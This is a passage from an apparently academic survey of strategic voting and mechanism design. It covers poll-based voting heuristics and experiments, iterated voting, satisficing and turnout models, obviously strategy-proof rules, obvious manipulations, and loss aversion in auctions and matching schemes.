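| Local dominance | r = 0.01 | a |
| Local dominance | r = 0.08 | b |
| Local dominance with leader bias | r = 0.01 | d |
| Local dominance with leader bias | r = 0.08 | b |
| Attainability-utility, β = 10 | α = 0.2 | d |
| Attainability-utility, β = 10 | α = 1 | b |
| Attainability-utility, β = 10 | α = 1.8 | a |
| Expected utility | voter imagines 10,000 voters | d |
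| Expected utility | voter imagines 8 voters | b |

The last two rows apply the calculus of voting, assuming that the other votes are drawn at random in the poll's proportions. In a large electorate, the only near-tie worth considering is between d and e, but among eight voters, b could easily tie for first place.

None of the rules selects c or e. The voter prefers b to c, and b is also more popular than c. Likewise, the voter prefers d to e, and d is more popular than e. *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, calls a vote for a candidate like c or e unjustified.

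### How people vote after seeing a poll

In *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, Tal, Meir and Gal (2015) had people vote in plurality elections with three candidates. A computer assigned each person a ranking of the candidates and showed them a poll of 103, 1,009 or 10,007 voters. After the person voted, it drew the other votes at random in the poll's proportions. When their favourite was last in the poll, 65 to 70 per cent of people switched to their second choice. When their favourite was second, many voted for the leader. Switching to the leader can't raise a voter's expected earnings, because the most likely near-tie is then between the leader and the favourite.

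In Fairstein and colleagues' 2018 paper, about 10 to 15 per cent of the subjects always voted honestly, about 40 per cent often compromised when their favourite was last, and about half also tended to follow the leader. Spenkuch, by contrast, rejected the idea that German voters simply enjoyed backing the winner.

For the 2019 study, Fairstein and colleagues recruited about 520 people online, who made more than 14,000 decisions in up to 36 rounds each. Most earned 10 cents if their favourite won, 5 cents for their second choice and nothing for their third. The researchers also used Tal and colleagues' data and the twelve-voter elections from Tyszler and Schram's experiment, where the other voters' first preferences served as the poll. To test each rule, Fairstein and colleagues split each person's decisions into ten parts and predicted each part with the rule fitted to the other nine.

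Attainability-utility made the fewest errors in all four datasets, although in Tyszler and Schram's data it was not significantly better than the version with α fixed at 1. Local dominance with leader bias came second. Expected-utility voting and plain local dominance, which both ignore leader bias, did much worse, so much of attainability-utility's advantage may come from accounting for this bias. When Fairstein and colleagues replaced attainability with each candidate's actual probability of winning, the predictions did not improve. They conclude that people judge candidates one at a time instead of comparing possible ties.

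They also compared the rule with a random forest, a machine-learning method that finds patterns in many features of the data, trained on all the voters at once. Attainability-utility, fitted to each person separately, predicted about 100 of the 335 people better than the random forest did. Most of the random forest's advantage came from a group of voters whom the rule predicted badly.

The rule's errors depended heavily on the order of the candidates in the poll.

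| Order in the poll, from most to least popular | Share of votes predicted wrongly, across the four sets of data |
|---|---|
| Favourite, second choice, third choice | 5–11% |
| Favourite, third choice, second choice | 5–11% |
| Second choice, favourite, third choice | 22–27% |
| Third choice, favourite, second choice | 20–34% |
| Second choice, third choice, favourite | 23–30% |
| Third choice, second choice, favourite | 36–47% |

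When the favourite leads, almost any theory predicts an honest vote, so low errors there are weak evidence for the rule. In the last row, where the poll reverses the voter's preferences, each of the three candidates was a common choice. A random guess would be wrong 67 per cent of the time, so the rule still does better than chance, but it does worst on the polls where the choice is hardest.

Some people voted almost at random. The prediction error was below 18 per cent for people who never cast an unjustified vote and almost 50 per cent for those who cast more than two. People also described their own behaviour unreliably, and some who said they would never vote for their least preferred candidate did so. The attainability-utility rule predicted 129 people best and the k-pragmatist rule 120. Fairstein and colleagues lean towards the view that one rule fits nearly everybody and that they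 had too few votes per person to estimate its settings. The results are also consistent with people using different rules.

The experiments have several limits as evidence about elections:

- **Stakes.** The subjects' earnings hardly depended on their votes. Even with 103 voters, Tal and colleagues put the chance of a tie between the top two at about 0.9 per cent in one of their polls, so following the leader cost almost nothing. That is also true in a national election, but it means the experiments can't show whether leader bias would survive in a committee.
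- **Preferences.** The computer assigned the rankings, so nobody had any loyalty to a candidate. Real voters do, and they desert less often. In Spenkuch's German data about 35 per cent abandoned a hopeless favourite, compared with the 65 to 70 per cent who switched in the laboratory.
- **Candidates.** With only three candidates, different rules often recommend the same vote. Fairstein and colleagues expect their rule's advantage to grow with more candidates, because it avoids comparing pairs, but their data can't test this.

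Rational choice theory did better in *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009), an experiment in which subjects had assigned positions on a line. It predicted individual votes very well in one-round plurality elections and under approval voting, where voters may support any number of candidates. Tal and colleagues cite related work by Karine Van der Straeten and others, which concludes that people follow the predictions of equilibrium theory only in very simple settings and use rules of thumb when the calculation is complex.

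Experiments with five candidates have mostly used approval voting, where different rules of thumb apply. One is Jean-François Laslier's leader rule, which is to approve everyone you like better than the expected winner, and the expected winner too if you prefer them to the runner-up. In the poll above, that means approving everyone except e. *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019) tested 104 people on elections in which up to three of the other votes were missing. *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2019) included a scenario with three seats in which two candidates had four votes each and the other three had one each. The voter would earn 5, 10 or 25 cents depending on which of those three took the last seat. Approving only the 25-cent candidate got that candidate elected, but approving all three caused a tie that was broken in favour of the 5-cent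 candidate.

Rules of thumb are hard to use for comparing voting systems because the right rule depends on the system. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) objects that the choice of rule is largely arbitrary, so a system may look better or worse depending on the behaviour a researcher assumes.

### Changing votes after seeing the count

Some committees and many online polls let people change their votes after seeing the count. In iterated voting, voters start from some set of ballots, usually honest ones, and one voter at a time may switch until nobody wants to switch.

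Suppose first that voters know the current ballots exactly and switch whenever doing so immediately gives them a better result. If this process stops, it has reached a Nash equilibrium, but it may not stop. In Meir's example of a process that doesn't stop, one person always votes for a, and ties go to the earlier letter. Voter 1 ranks the options a, b, c and voter 2 ranks them c, b, a.

| Step | Ballots of voters 1 and 2 | Winner |
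|---|---|---|
| Start | b, c | a |
| Voter 2 switches to b | b, b | b |
| Voter 1 switches to c | c, b | a |
| Voter 2 switches to c | c, c | c |
| Voter 1 switches to b | b, c | a |

The last row is the same as the first, so the process can repeat forever. This happens because voter 1 restores a's lead by taking votes from b or c, not by voting for a. If voters only switch to a candidate who then wins, a plurality election always stops within m²n² steps. Under most other common rules, voters can cycle even if they start by voting honestly, although this almost never happens in simulations.

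Tal and colleagues had groups of three, five or seven people vote in this way. Excluding people who voted randomly or always honestly, 90 per cent kept their vote when no switch would immediately help them. When a switch would help, about 35 per cent still kept their vote, and nearly all the others made it. People thus responded to immediate gains but were reluctant to switch.

In a large electorate, one changed vote almost never changes the winner, so voters with exact information usually keep their original vote. Uncertainty gives them a reason to switch. In an example from Meir and colleagues, 45 of 100 voters support a, 40 support b and 15 support c. Suppose 11 of c's supporters prefer b to a, the other four prefer a to b, and all of a's supporters rank b second. Then b is the Condorcet winner, but a wins if everyone votes honestly.

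If voters think each score might be wrong by one vote, only a can win and nobody changes their vote. If they allow for errors of ten votes, a and b are the possible winners, so all of c's supporters switch to b, who wins by 51 votes to 49. If they allow for errors of twenty votes, c can win too and everyone votes for their favourite. Voting is therefore most strategic at a moderate level of uncertainty.

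Meir and colleagues proved that if n voters choosing among m candidates are all equally uncertain, start by voting honestly and switch one at a time, they stop after at most n(m − 1) switches. A voter who switches always chooses their favourite possible winner, so a candidate who can't win never gains votes. The leader's supporters have no reason to leave, so the leading score never falls. The set of possible winners can therefore only shrink, and each switch takes a voter to a candidate they like less, which can happen at most m − 1 times per voter. Meir later extended the guarantee to any starting ballots and to voters with different levels of uncertainty. It fails if several voters can switch at once, because the supporters of two similar candidates may each move to the other candidate, as in the divided majority.

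Meir and colleagues also simulated plurality elections with 108 different distributions of preferences. As voters switched more, the winners were better by most measures, including voters' average satisfaction and how often the Condorcet winner won. When switching was at its peak, two candidates received more than 75 per cent of votes, which matches Duverger's law that plurality elections tend to become contests between two candidates. At that peak, 75 to 85 per cent of runs for the same electorate elected the same winner, even though they started from random ballots. This is a more definite prediction than Myerson and Weber's theory gives, since that theory allows several equilibria. When voters differed in how uncertain they were, a few stayed with minor candidates, as some do in real elections.

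The improvement depends on how the simulated voters behave, and they have no leader bias. In the example with 100 voters, b wins by two votes, so a would have won if two of b's supporters had followed the poll's leader. In the poll experiments, about half of the subjects tended to follow the leader. Capozza and colleagues' Indian voters had the opposite problem, since polls hardly changed how they intended to vote. The effect of switching is less clear under other voting rules. Meir reports that strategic switching makes instant runoff more likely to elect the Condorcet winner, but that under Borda's rule it can elect a candidate with a far lower honest score than the original winner.

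### Voters who settle for enough

A voter might look for a ballot that is good enough instead of the best one. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. *Robust Satisficing Voting* (Davidovitch and Ben-Haim, 2010) applies the idea to a voter who has estimates of the chances of near-ties but doesn't trust them. The voter sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the ballot that can tolerate the largest error in the estimates and still reach that minimum.

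The voter who values a's victory at 1, b's at 0.5 and c's at nothing now estimates that 70 per cent of near-ties would be between b and c, 15 per cent between a and b, and 15 per cent between a and c. On these estimates, voting for b has a higher expected value than voting for a. The table gives the lowest value of each vote if every estimate might be wrong by a given proportion.

| Possible error in each estimate | Vote for a | Vote for b |
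|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| 20% | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| 40% | 0.135 | 0.105 |
| 60% | 0.090 | 0.020 |

If the voter needs a value of at least 0.1, voting for a achieves it despite errors of up to 56 per cent, while voting for b does so only with errors of up to 41 per cent, so the voter votes honestly for a. If the voter needs 0.2, b is the safer choice. Voting for a favourite can never make the result worse, but a vote for b might defeat a, and that risk is greater if the voter has underestimated the chance of a tie between them.

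Davidovitch and Ben-Haim prove that such a voter is biased towards honesty under plurality, compared with an expected-utility voter, and that similar results hold under Borda's rule and approval voting. They suggest that this explains why strategic voting is rarer than theory predicts. In the Canadian election of 1988, for instance, André Blais and Richard Nadeau estimated that 6 per cent of voters voted strategically, while 20 per cent had reason to. But expressive voting explains the same pattern, and the minimum acceptable value is hard to observe, so a theorist can choose whatever value fits the data. The model also can't explain why people switch to the leader when their favourite is second, because an expected-utility voter is honest in that case, and Davidovitch and Ben-Haim's voter is honest whenever the expected-utility voter is.

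*A Behavioral Model of Turnout* (Bendor, Diermeier and Ting, 2003) goes further and assumes that citizens don't estimate anything about the next election. Each citizen has some probability of voting and an aspiration level, the payoff they regard as satisfactory. After each election they compare their payoff with that level. If the payoff is higher, they become more likely to repeat what they did, and if it is lower, less likely. The aspiration level then moves towards the payoff they received. Sometimes a citizen isn't paying attention and changes nothing.

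Suppose winning is worth 1 and voting costs 0.25. A citizen with an aspiration level of 0.5 is satisfied after a win, whether they voted (0.75) or stayed at home (1), and dissatisfied after a loss (−0.25 or 0). People who voted and won become more likely to vote next time, and so do people who stayed at home and lost. They don't consider whether their own ballot decided the election, so the tiny chance of a tie doesn't discourage them. In Bendor and colleagues' simulations, turnout remained substantial with a million voters, even though voting was costly for everyone. As in real elections, turnout fell as voting became more costly and as the two sides became less equal in size.

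This accounts for turnout without adding a sense of duty to the calculus of voting. The model also makes the testable prediction that turnout will decline in new democracies. Its main weakness is that people have few chances to learn by trial and error from national elections, which are held only every few years and have results that depend on many things besides whether they vote. Bendor, Diermeier, David Siegel and Michael Ting extended the approach in their book *A Behavioral Theory of Elections*, in which both voters and candidates adapt by trial and error and look for satisfactory choices instead of the best ones (Kellogg School of Management, 2011).

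### Between possible results and probabilities

A local-dominance voter treats a result as either possible or impossible, while an expected-utility voter gives every result an exact probability. Most people's beliefs probably lie in between. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) represents such beliefs by a set of probabilities. For instance, a voter might be sure that another voter is at least as likely to vote for a as for b, without being able to say how much more likely.

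In one of their examples, three people vote by plurality, and ties go to the earlier letter. Voter 2 ranks the options b, c, a and is considering whether to switch from b to c. Voter 3 will certainly vote for c. Voter 1 will vote for a or b. Half of voter 2's evidence points to a, and the other half doesn't distinguish between the two. If voter 1 votes for a, switching to c elects c instead of a, a gain for voter 2. If voter 1 votes for b, switching elects c instead of b, a loss. Counting a gain as 1 and a loss as −1, the expected gain from switching is between

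½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 and ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

A local-dominance voter would stay with b, because switching could bring a loss. An expected-utility voter would first have to decide how to divide the undecided half of the evidence. In Surugue and Destercke's model, even a pessimist switches, because the lowest expected gain from switching is zero and the highest is positive. Local dominance, Myerson and Weber's probabilities and Conitzer and colleagues' incomplete preferences are special cases of the model.

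Surugue and Destercke prove that iterated plurality voting always stops if voters are pessimistic enough and give less weight to results further from the poll. But if voters treat every result close to the poll as equally likely and switch whenever the gains outnumber the losses, voting may never stop. In an example with ten voters and four candidates, two voters keep switching back and forth.

Nobody has yet tested the model on real voters, and Surugue and Destercke say that a practical version would have to keep the number of parameters from growing too large. Haile and colleagues' criticism of quantal response applies here too, since a model that can describe more kinds of behaviour is harder to contradict. Even for attainability-utility, which has only two main settings per person, Fairstein and colleagues often had too few votes from each person to estimate the settings well.

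## Rules where honesty is best but people do not see it

People use rules of thumb because the best ballot is hard to find. Under a strategy-proof rule, the honest ballot is always best, but voters still have to realise this or believe whoever tells them, and many do neither.

Most of the evidence comes from auctions and from schemes that match people to jobs or university places. In a laboratory auction the experimenter sets what the prize is worth to each bidder, so a dishonest bid is easy to recognise, whereas nobody can observe a voter's true preferences in an election.

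### Misreporting in auctions and matching schemes

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the object is worth to the bidder. If it is worth 40 dollars, raising the bid to 50 changes the result only when the highest rival bid lies between 40 and 50, and the bidder then wins but pays more than the object is worth. Lowering the bid to 30 changes the result only when the object would have cost between 30 and 40, and the bidder then loses it. The economist William Vickrey, who analysed this auction in 1961, pointed out that it is equivalent to an ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, because choosing when to drop out amounts to choosing a bid.

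People bid differently in ascending auctions and second-price sealed-bid auctions, even though honest bidding is the best strategy in both. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes a 1987 experiment in which John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin assigned each subject to one format for thirty auctions in a row. If everyone bids honestly, the price equals the second-highest value. This happened in 76 per cent of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20 per cent of the sealed ones, where prices were still far from that value after thirty rounds.

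People misreport their preferences even when the stakes are high. The US medical match assigns new doctors to their first jobs by combining the applicants' rankings with the hospitals'. An applicant has about one chance in 10,000 of being able to gain by misreporting, and the organisers tell applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference. Yet 17 per cent of applicants in a survey said they had submitted an untruthful ranking. In an experiment by Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek, 23 per cent of medical students who had just been through the match misreported when they played a version of it for money.

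Students applying to Hungarian universities or Israeli graduate programmes in psychology can list the same course twice, with and without a scholarship. Some rank the place without the scholarship higher, although the scholarship is worth thousands of euros. Reasons that an economist cannot see are unlikely to explain this, because the course is the same. The Israeli organisers gave a public lecture showing that honesty was best, but it clearly did not convince every applicant.

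Participants who cannot check a claim that honesty is best can reasonably distrust it, since such claims have sometimes been false. The medical match once used a different method and wrongly told applicants that honesty was best under that one too. Google made the same mistake about its early advertising auctions.

### What makes honesty obvious

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) offers an explanation of why the ascending auction is easier. Suppose the object is worth 40 dollars to a bidder and the price has reached 30. Dropping out is certain to bring nothing, while staying in until 40 brings either nothing or a profit. The worst result of staying is therefore as good as the best result of leaving, so the bidder does not need to consider what anyone else will do. In the sealed auction, an honest bid of 40 might win nothing, while a bid of 50 might win the object for 10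 dollars. The honest bid is still better, but the bidder can see this only by comparing the two bids for each amount that others might bid.

Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, from any point where it first differs from another strategy, its worst possible result is at least as good as the other's best possible result. A mechanism, meaning a set of rules that turns people's actions into a result, is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy that amounts to being honest.

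Majority rule between two options is strategy-proof but fails this test. Take three voters, the first of whom prefers a to b.

| Votes of the other two | First voter honestly votes for a | First voter falsely votes for b |
|---|---|---|
| Both for a | a wins | a wins |
| One for each | a wins | b wins |
| Both for b | b wins | b wins |

The honest vote does at least as well as the false one in every row. But the worst result of honesty is b, in the last row, and the best result of lying is a, in the first, so a voter who compares only these two results cannot tell that honesty is best. The voter has to see that the choice of ballot matters only in the middle row. Most of Esponda and Vespa's subjects failed at this kind of contingent reasoning.

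Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a voter incapable of contingent reasoning could recognise it as dominant. Such a voter knows which results each action can lead to, but not how those results depend on what others do. To this voter, majority rule looks the same as a perverse rule that elects the option with fewer votes, because under both rules a vote for either option might lead to a or b. But under the perverse rule, a voter who prefers a should vote for b.

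Under unanimity rule, the worst result of voting honestly is at least as good as the best result of lying, even if everyone votes at once and in secret. Suppose a replaces the existing arrangement, b, only if all three voters agree. A voter who prefers b can keep it for certain by voting against the change. A voter who prefers a may still end up with b after voting honestly, but voting against a would guarantee b.

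Unanimity also gives strategic jurors a reason to vote against their evidence. The two results are compatible because Li's test, as applied here, assumes that voters already know which option they prefer. Jurors want the same verdict but are unsure which one is right, so the others' votes can change which verdict a juror prefers.

When voters take turns under majority rule, honesty is still not obvious to the first voter, who faces all three rows of the table. It becomes obvious to the third voter if the first two split, because the third can see that their own ballot decides the outcome.

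Li also connects simplicity with trust. If the organiser deals with each participant in private, and participants can detect cheating only from their own messages and the final result, the rules the organiser can credibly promise to follow are exactly the obviously strategy-proof ones. Under unanimity, a voter who opposed the change and then sees it adopted knows that the organiser cheated, whereas a voter on the losing side of a secret majority vote has no such evidence.

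### Which voting rules pass

Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, identified every obviously strategyproof mechanism for two options that lets either option win, and called these mechanisms proto-dictatorships. The organiser approaches voters one at a time and lets each either settle the outcome on one particular option or pass. That option can differ from voter to voter. If everyone else passes, the last voter chooses between the two. Unanimity is the special case in which everyone before the last voter may settle the outcome only on b.

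*On Obvious Strategy-proofness and Single-peakedness* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2019) shows that only two of these rules treat all voters alike. Under one, *a* wins if at least one person votes for it, and under the other, *a* wins only if everybody does. To see why, suppose that *a* needs some number of votes between these extremes. The first voter cannot settle the result with either ballot, so both options stay possible however they vote. The worst result of an honest vote is then the option this voter likes less, and the best result of a false vote is the option they like more.

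With more than two options, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out any acceptable strategy-proof rule unless preferences are restricted, as they are when the street chooses a library site and everybody prefers sites nearer to their own favourite. Choosing the median favourite is then strategy-proof. With three or more residents, however, it is not obviously strategy-proof, because the worst possible result of honesty is worse for the first resident asked than the best possible result of lying. If this resident is honest, the others might all name the site the resident likes least, whereas if the resident lies, they might all name the resident's favourite.

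Arribillaga and colleagues find that the obviously strategy-proof rules that treat residents alike all have a default site. The library goes there if the default is anyone's favourite, or if some residents want the library further east and others further west. If everyone's favourite is on the same side of the default, the library goes to the favourite nearest the default. Suppose there are five sites, numbered from west to east, and site 3 is the default. If three residents' favourites are 1, 4 and 5, the library goes to site 3, whereas the median is site 4. If their favourites are 4, 5 and 5, it goes to site 4, whereas the median is site 5.

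The organiser can reach the same result by moving the library one site at a time and letting any resident stop it. A resident whose favourite site lies further on loses nothing by letting the library continue, provided they stop it when it reaches their favourite, because it can then only end up at the present site or one they like better. If the default is the western end of the street, the rule always picks the most westerly favourite.

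If residents need not count equally, more rules pass the test. Bade and Gonczarowski call them dictatorships with safeguards against extremism. One resident may choose freely among a range of central sites but needs others' consent to choose a site outside that range, and the further out the site is, the more people must agree. When the options are discrete, as sites are, a proto-dictatorship can also make a last decision between two neighbouring sites.

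These results show that requiring honesty to be obviously best has serious drawbacks. Under the default rule, one resident can keep the library at site 3 even if everybody else wants it elsewhere. Arribillaga and colleagues describe the standard as very restrictive when everyone shares the same result, as in voting. But they found that it excluded nothing in a related problem, in which people divide a quantity and each receives a separate share.

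An obviously strategy-proof mechanism also protects against manipulation by groups, since no coalition can depart from honesty in a way that benefits every member. If one could, the first member to depart would have a chance to end up better off than honesty might leave them, which Li's definition rules out. Under such a rule, Florida's Nader supporters in 2000 could not all have gained by voting dishonestly together.

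People may still be honest under a rule even if they cannot recognise honesty as best without contingent reasoning. In a vote between two options, naming the one you prefer is the obvious thing to do even without reasoning. In a sealed auction, people who do not think it through are misled by the idea that a higher bid improves their chance of winning. The auction evidence therefore does not show that voters misreport in two-option majority votes, although some might do so under a rule as unfamiliar as the median.

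One way to soften the standard is to assume that people can reason case by case about some voters but not others. *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2024) divides the electorate into groups. Each voter treats the votes of their own group as fixed, as they might after talking with its members, and compares the worst case with the best case over everyone else. With a single group, this is ordinary strategy-proofness, and with every voter in a separate group, it is Li's standard.

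Intermediate divisions allow additional rules. Suppose a group of three votes first and a group of two votes afterwards. If all three in the first group choose a, a wins. If one or none does, b wins. If exactly two do, a wins only if both members of the second group choose it. A member of the first group who prefers a can consider how the other two might vote. If both choose a, voting for a makes a win. If one does, voting for a keeps a in contention, whereas voting for b makes b win. If neither does, b wins either way.

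### Planning ahead and guessing at beliefs

Obvious dominance removes the need to reason about other people's hidden moves but not the need to plan one's own. Chess is the standard example, because good players still miss obviously dominant strategies. If White can force a win from some position, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, since its worst result is a win and no alternative can do better.

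In *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, Pycia and Troyan (2023) therefore vary how many of their own future moves people can plan. An action passes their test if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever happens at the moves outside the plan. Unlimited planning gives Li's standard, planning only the next move gives one-step simplicity, and planning no future moves gives strong obvious strategy-proofness. The standards get stricter in that order, so fewer rules meet each one.

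A single unanimous vote meets the strictest of these standards, since each person acts once. The moving library meets the middle one. At each site, a resident whose favourite is further on can think, "If I let it continue, I can stop it at the next site, which I like better than this one." Someone who could not plan even one move ahead might fear that the library would go past their favourite if they let it continue. Pycia and Troyan show that under the strictest standard each person has essentially one move that matters, usually a choice from a menu.

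A different approach is to accept that some people will have no dominant strategy, but limit what they need to know about one another. In 2019, Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li proposed looking for mechanisms in which people can choose well using only their beliefs about others' preferences, without guessing what the others believe. These mechanisms, which they call strategically simple, include all strategy-proof mechanisms and some others.

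In one of their examples, which Li recounts, the members of a committee each rank all the options while the chairperson simultaneously picks two of them. Of those two, the option that a majority ranks higher wins. A member never gains by giving a false ranking, because an honest one supports the option they prefer in whatever pair the chairperson picks.

The chairperson does have to estimate what the members want, but needs no theory of what they believe about the chairperson or about each other. Suppose a is worth 1 to the chairperson, b is worth 0.5 and c is worth nothing, and that a would beat b with probability 0.3 and c with probability 0.6. Putting a against b is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average, and putting a against c is worth 0.6, so the chairperson picks a and b.

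The example also shows a limit of strategic simplicity, which assumes that members avoid rankings that can only hurt them. A majority vote between the chosen pair has the same structure as the three-row table, so honesty is not obviously best for the members in the sense of *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. The chairperson does not have to guess at beliefs, but the mechanism relies on the members to vote honestly by habit or to see that honesty is best, which auction bidders often failed to see.

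### Lies that are easy to spot

These standards all concern whether people can see that honesty is best. In 2020, Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill instead asked whether people can see that a particular lie would benefit them. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2022) gives the definition, which assumes a voter who knows nothing about the others and considers only which options could win after each ballot. A lie that can benefit the voter is an obvious manipulation if its worst possible result is better than honesty's worst, or its best possible result is better than honesty's best.

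Voter 3's lie in Meir's Borda election does not qualify. The true ranking is a, b, c, d and the false ballot is a, c, d, b. With either ballot, the best possible result is a and the worst is d. For example, if voter 3 is honest and the others submit d, a, b, c and d, c, b, a, then d beats a by 6 points to 5. The lie elects voter 3's favourite in some cases, but a voter who knows only the range of possible results would not notice this.

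According to Arribillaga and Bonifacio, *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (Aziz and Lam, 2021) proves that a rule has no obvious manipulations if it always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, or if no single ballot can exclude an option. Plurality with three or more voters meets the second condition, because the other voters can elect any option if they agree on it. Arribillaga and Bonifacio find that a rule that uses only first choices has no obvious manipulations exactly when any voter who can exclude an option does so with every ballot that does not put it first.

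For the library, this reverses the result when residents may have any preferences. Someone may like site 3 best, site 5 next and site 4 least, perhaps because site 4 is next to a noisy road. If the library goes to the most easterly favourite, this resident can get site 5 for certain by naming it, whereas honestly naming site 3 might put the library at site 4, so naming site 5 is an obvious manipulation. The median rule has no obvious manipulation, because two neighbours who agree can always put the library where they like, whatever this resident names.

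| Rule, with three or more voters | Preferences allowed | Honesty always best | Honesty obviously best | Has obvious manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, two options | any | yes | no | no |
| Unanimity, two options | any | yes | yes | no |
| Median favourite | nearer sites are better | yes | no | no |
| Most easterly favourite | nearer sites are better | yes | yes | no |
| Median favourite | any | no | no | no |
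| Most easterly favourite | any | no | no | yes |
| Plurality, three or more options | any | no | no | no |

When a voter can settle a matter alone, it is obvious that honesty is best if preferences suit the rule, and obvious that lying can help if they don't. Arribillaga and Bonifacio find the same pattern when a society elects any number of new members and each candidate needs a fixed number of votes. If members may have any preferences over the possible sets of newcomers, obvious manipulations arise exactly when a candidate needs only one vote or needs every vote. In a choice between two options, these same two quotas make it obvious that honesty is best.

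Plurality, in the last row of the table, shows a limit of this definition. It has no obvious manipulations, yet it is the rule under which researchers have most often found voters deserting hopeless favourites. The definition leaves out what voters know about how others will vote. A poll that shows their favourite in last place, for example, makes the advantage of switching easy to see. The definition also considers only one voter misreporting at a time, though most opportunities to manipulate large elections belong to groups. Work such as *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) has begun to address this gap.

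### Loss aversion

Some economists doubt that misreporting is a mistake. People may care about more than what they receive, and may hate to lose something they were hoping for. If the scholarship was unlikely anyway, a student who puts the ordinary place first gives up little and probably avoids the disappointment of being refused their first choice.

Loss aversion of this kind can explain part of the evidence for obvious strategy-proofness. Li ran an experiment in which four players divided four prizes. In one version, players took turns in random order, each picking from the prizes left. In the other, they submitted rankings and a computer picked for them in random order. The honest result occurred in 93 per cent of games when players picked in person and in 64 per cent when they submitted rankings. Li attributes the difference to the contingent reasoning that a ranking requires. But players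 who pick in person also know what is left, so they cannot be disappointed. Bnaya Dreyfuss, Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin showed in 2022 that loss aversion might account for the mistakes in the ranking version.

Kloosterman and Troyan (2024), in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, tested a related idea, that people value the same object more if they ranked it higher. Their subjects stated how much they valued several real goods, such as a backpack and a water bottle. They then ranked five of the goods, received one through a matching scheme and valued it again. When a computer picked in random order from the rankings, the average valuation rose by 2.87 dollars among people who received their first choice and fell by 0.69 dollars among those who received their fifth. Under another common scheme, which favours people who rank a good first, the first choice gained only about 0.60 dollars and the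 averages showed no clear trend. Rank did predict the change once the researchers controlled for other factors.

Only about 40 per cent of subjects ranked the goods honestly in the random-order scheme, against about 60 per cent in Li's experiment with money prizes. One would expect this gap if rank itself affects how much people enjoy a prize, but also if people offered money prizes simply copy down the order of the amounts, and so look honest without understanding the scheme. A further experiment by Dreyfuss and others, which Kloosterman and Troyan discuss, found more misreporting than loss aversion predicts. Loss aversion probably contributes to the errors but cannot be the whole cause.

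If loss aversion matters in elections, it is another motive, like expressive voting, that strategy-proofness does not remove. A voter who dreads being on the losing side may vote for the likely winner. An observer would have trouble distinguishing this from the leader bias that Fairstein and colleagues found in their poll experiments.

### Comparing neighbouring choices

Zhang (October 2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, agrees that people make mistakes but disputes what makes a mechanism easy. Suppose an object is worth 3.50 dollars, bids are in whole dollars, and a tie for the highest bid means no sale. The best sealed bid is 4. Comparing it with a bid of 7 means thinking about rival bids of 4, 5 and 6, while comparing it with a bid of 5 means thinking only about a rival bid of 4, against which 5 wins the object for more than it is worth. Each bid does worse than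 the neighbouring bid closer to 4, so a bidder who keeps moving to a better neighbour will reach 4.

A mechanism is easy in Zhang's sense if such steps always lead to a dominant strategy. Many familiar ones qualify, including the sealed second-price auction. Zhang argues that they still go wrong in practice because participants must submit a whole bid or ranking at once, with nothing to prompt them to compare neighbouring options. The ascending auction does prompt this comparison, since bidders decide at every price whether to leave now or stay one step longer. Its success could therefore come from this comparison instead of from obvious strategy-proofness.

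Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested which features of an ascending auction lead people to bid honestly. In one version, which Zhang calls the passive clock, bidders submitted a sealed bid and then watched the price rise while their bid was carried out automatically. They made no further decisions, so this version was no more obviously strategy-proof than an ordinary sealed auction. Other versions let bidders decide while the price rose and see when rivals left. In Zhang's reading, each change narrowed the gap in honest bidding between the sealed auction and the full ascending one.

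| Change to the sealed auction | Share of the gap it closed |
|---|---|
| Watching a rising price carry out the bid | about half |
| Deciding during the auction, which makes honesty obvious | 12 per cent, not statistically significant |
| Seeing rivals drop out | almost 40 per cent |

The feature that matters to Li's theory had the smallest effect. That does not establish Zhang's theory, because bidders who watched the clock after every auction may have learned from it. Zhang acknowledges this alternative and has proposed a further experiment. Li's contrast between picking in person and submitting a ranking is also still unexplained, and the evidence Zhang collects supports both channels to some degree.

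Two games show how far the accounts differ. In one of Zhang's examples, two players each choose a number from 0 to 10 and receive their own number plus, say, 20 times the other player's. Choosing 10 is plainly best, since raising your number by one adds one to your payoff whatever the other player does. But the game fails Li's test, because choosing 10 might bring only 10 while choosing 9 might bring 209. Chess, by contrast, passes Li's test if White can force a win, but a player who has made two errors may find no single move that improves matters.

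The two accounts also give different predictions for voting. By Zhang's reasoning, a majority vote between two options should be easy, because the two ballots lead to different results in only one of the three cases. The median should be easy too. If a resident names site 4 instead of site 3, the result changes only when the others' favourites lie on both sides of that step, and the library then moves from 3 to 4. A resident who prefers 4 can see that this move helps. By Li's test, majority rule and the median are both hard, and the default rule is easy. The auction experiments are not enough to show which predictions are right. An experiment with votes would need to distinguish people who see that honesty is best from people who name their favourite out of habit.

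## Why the theory of designing rules leans on rationality

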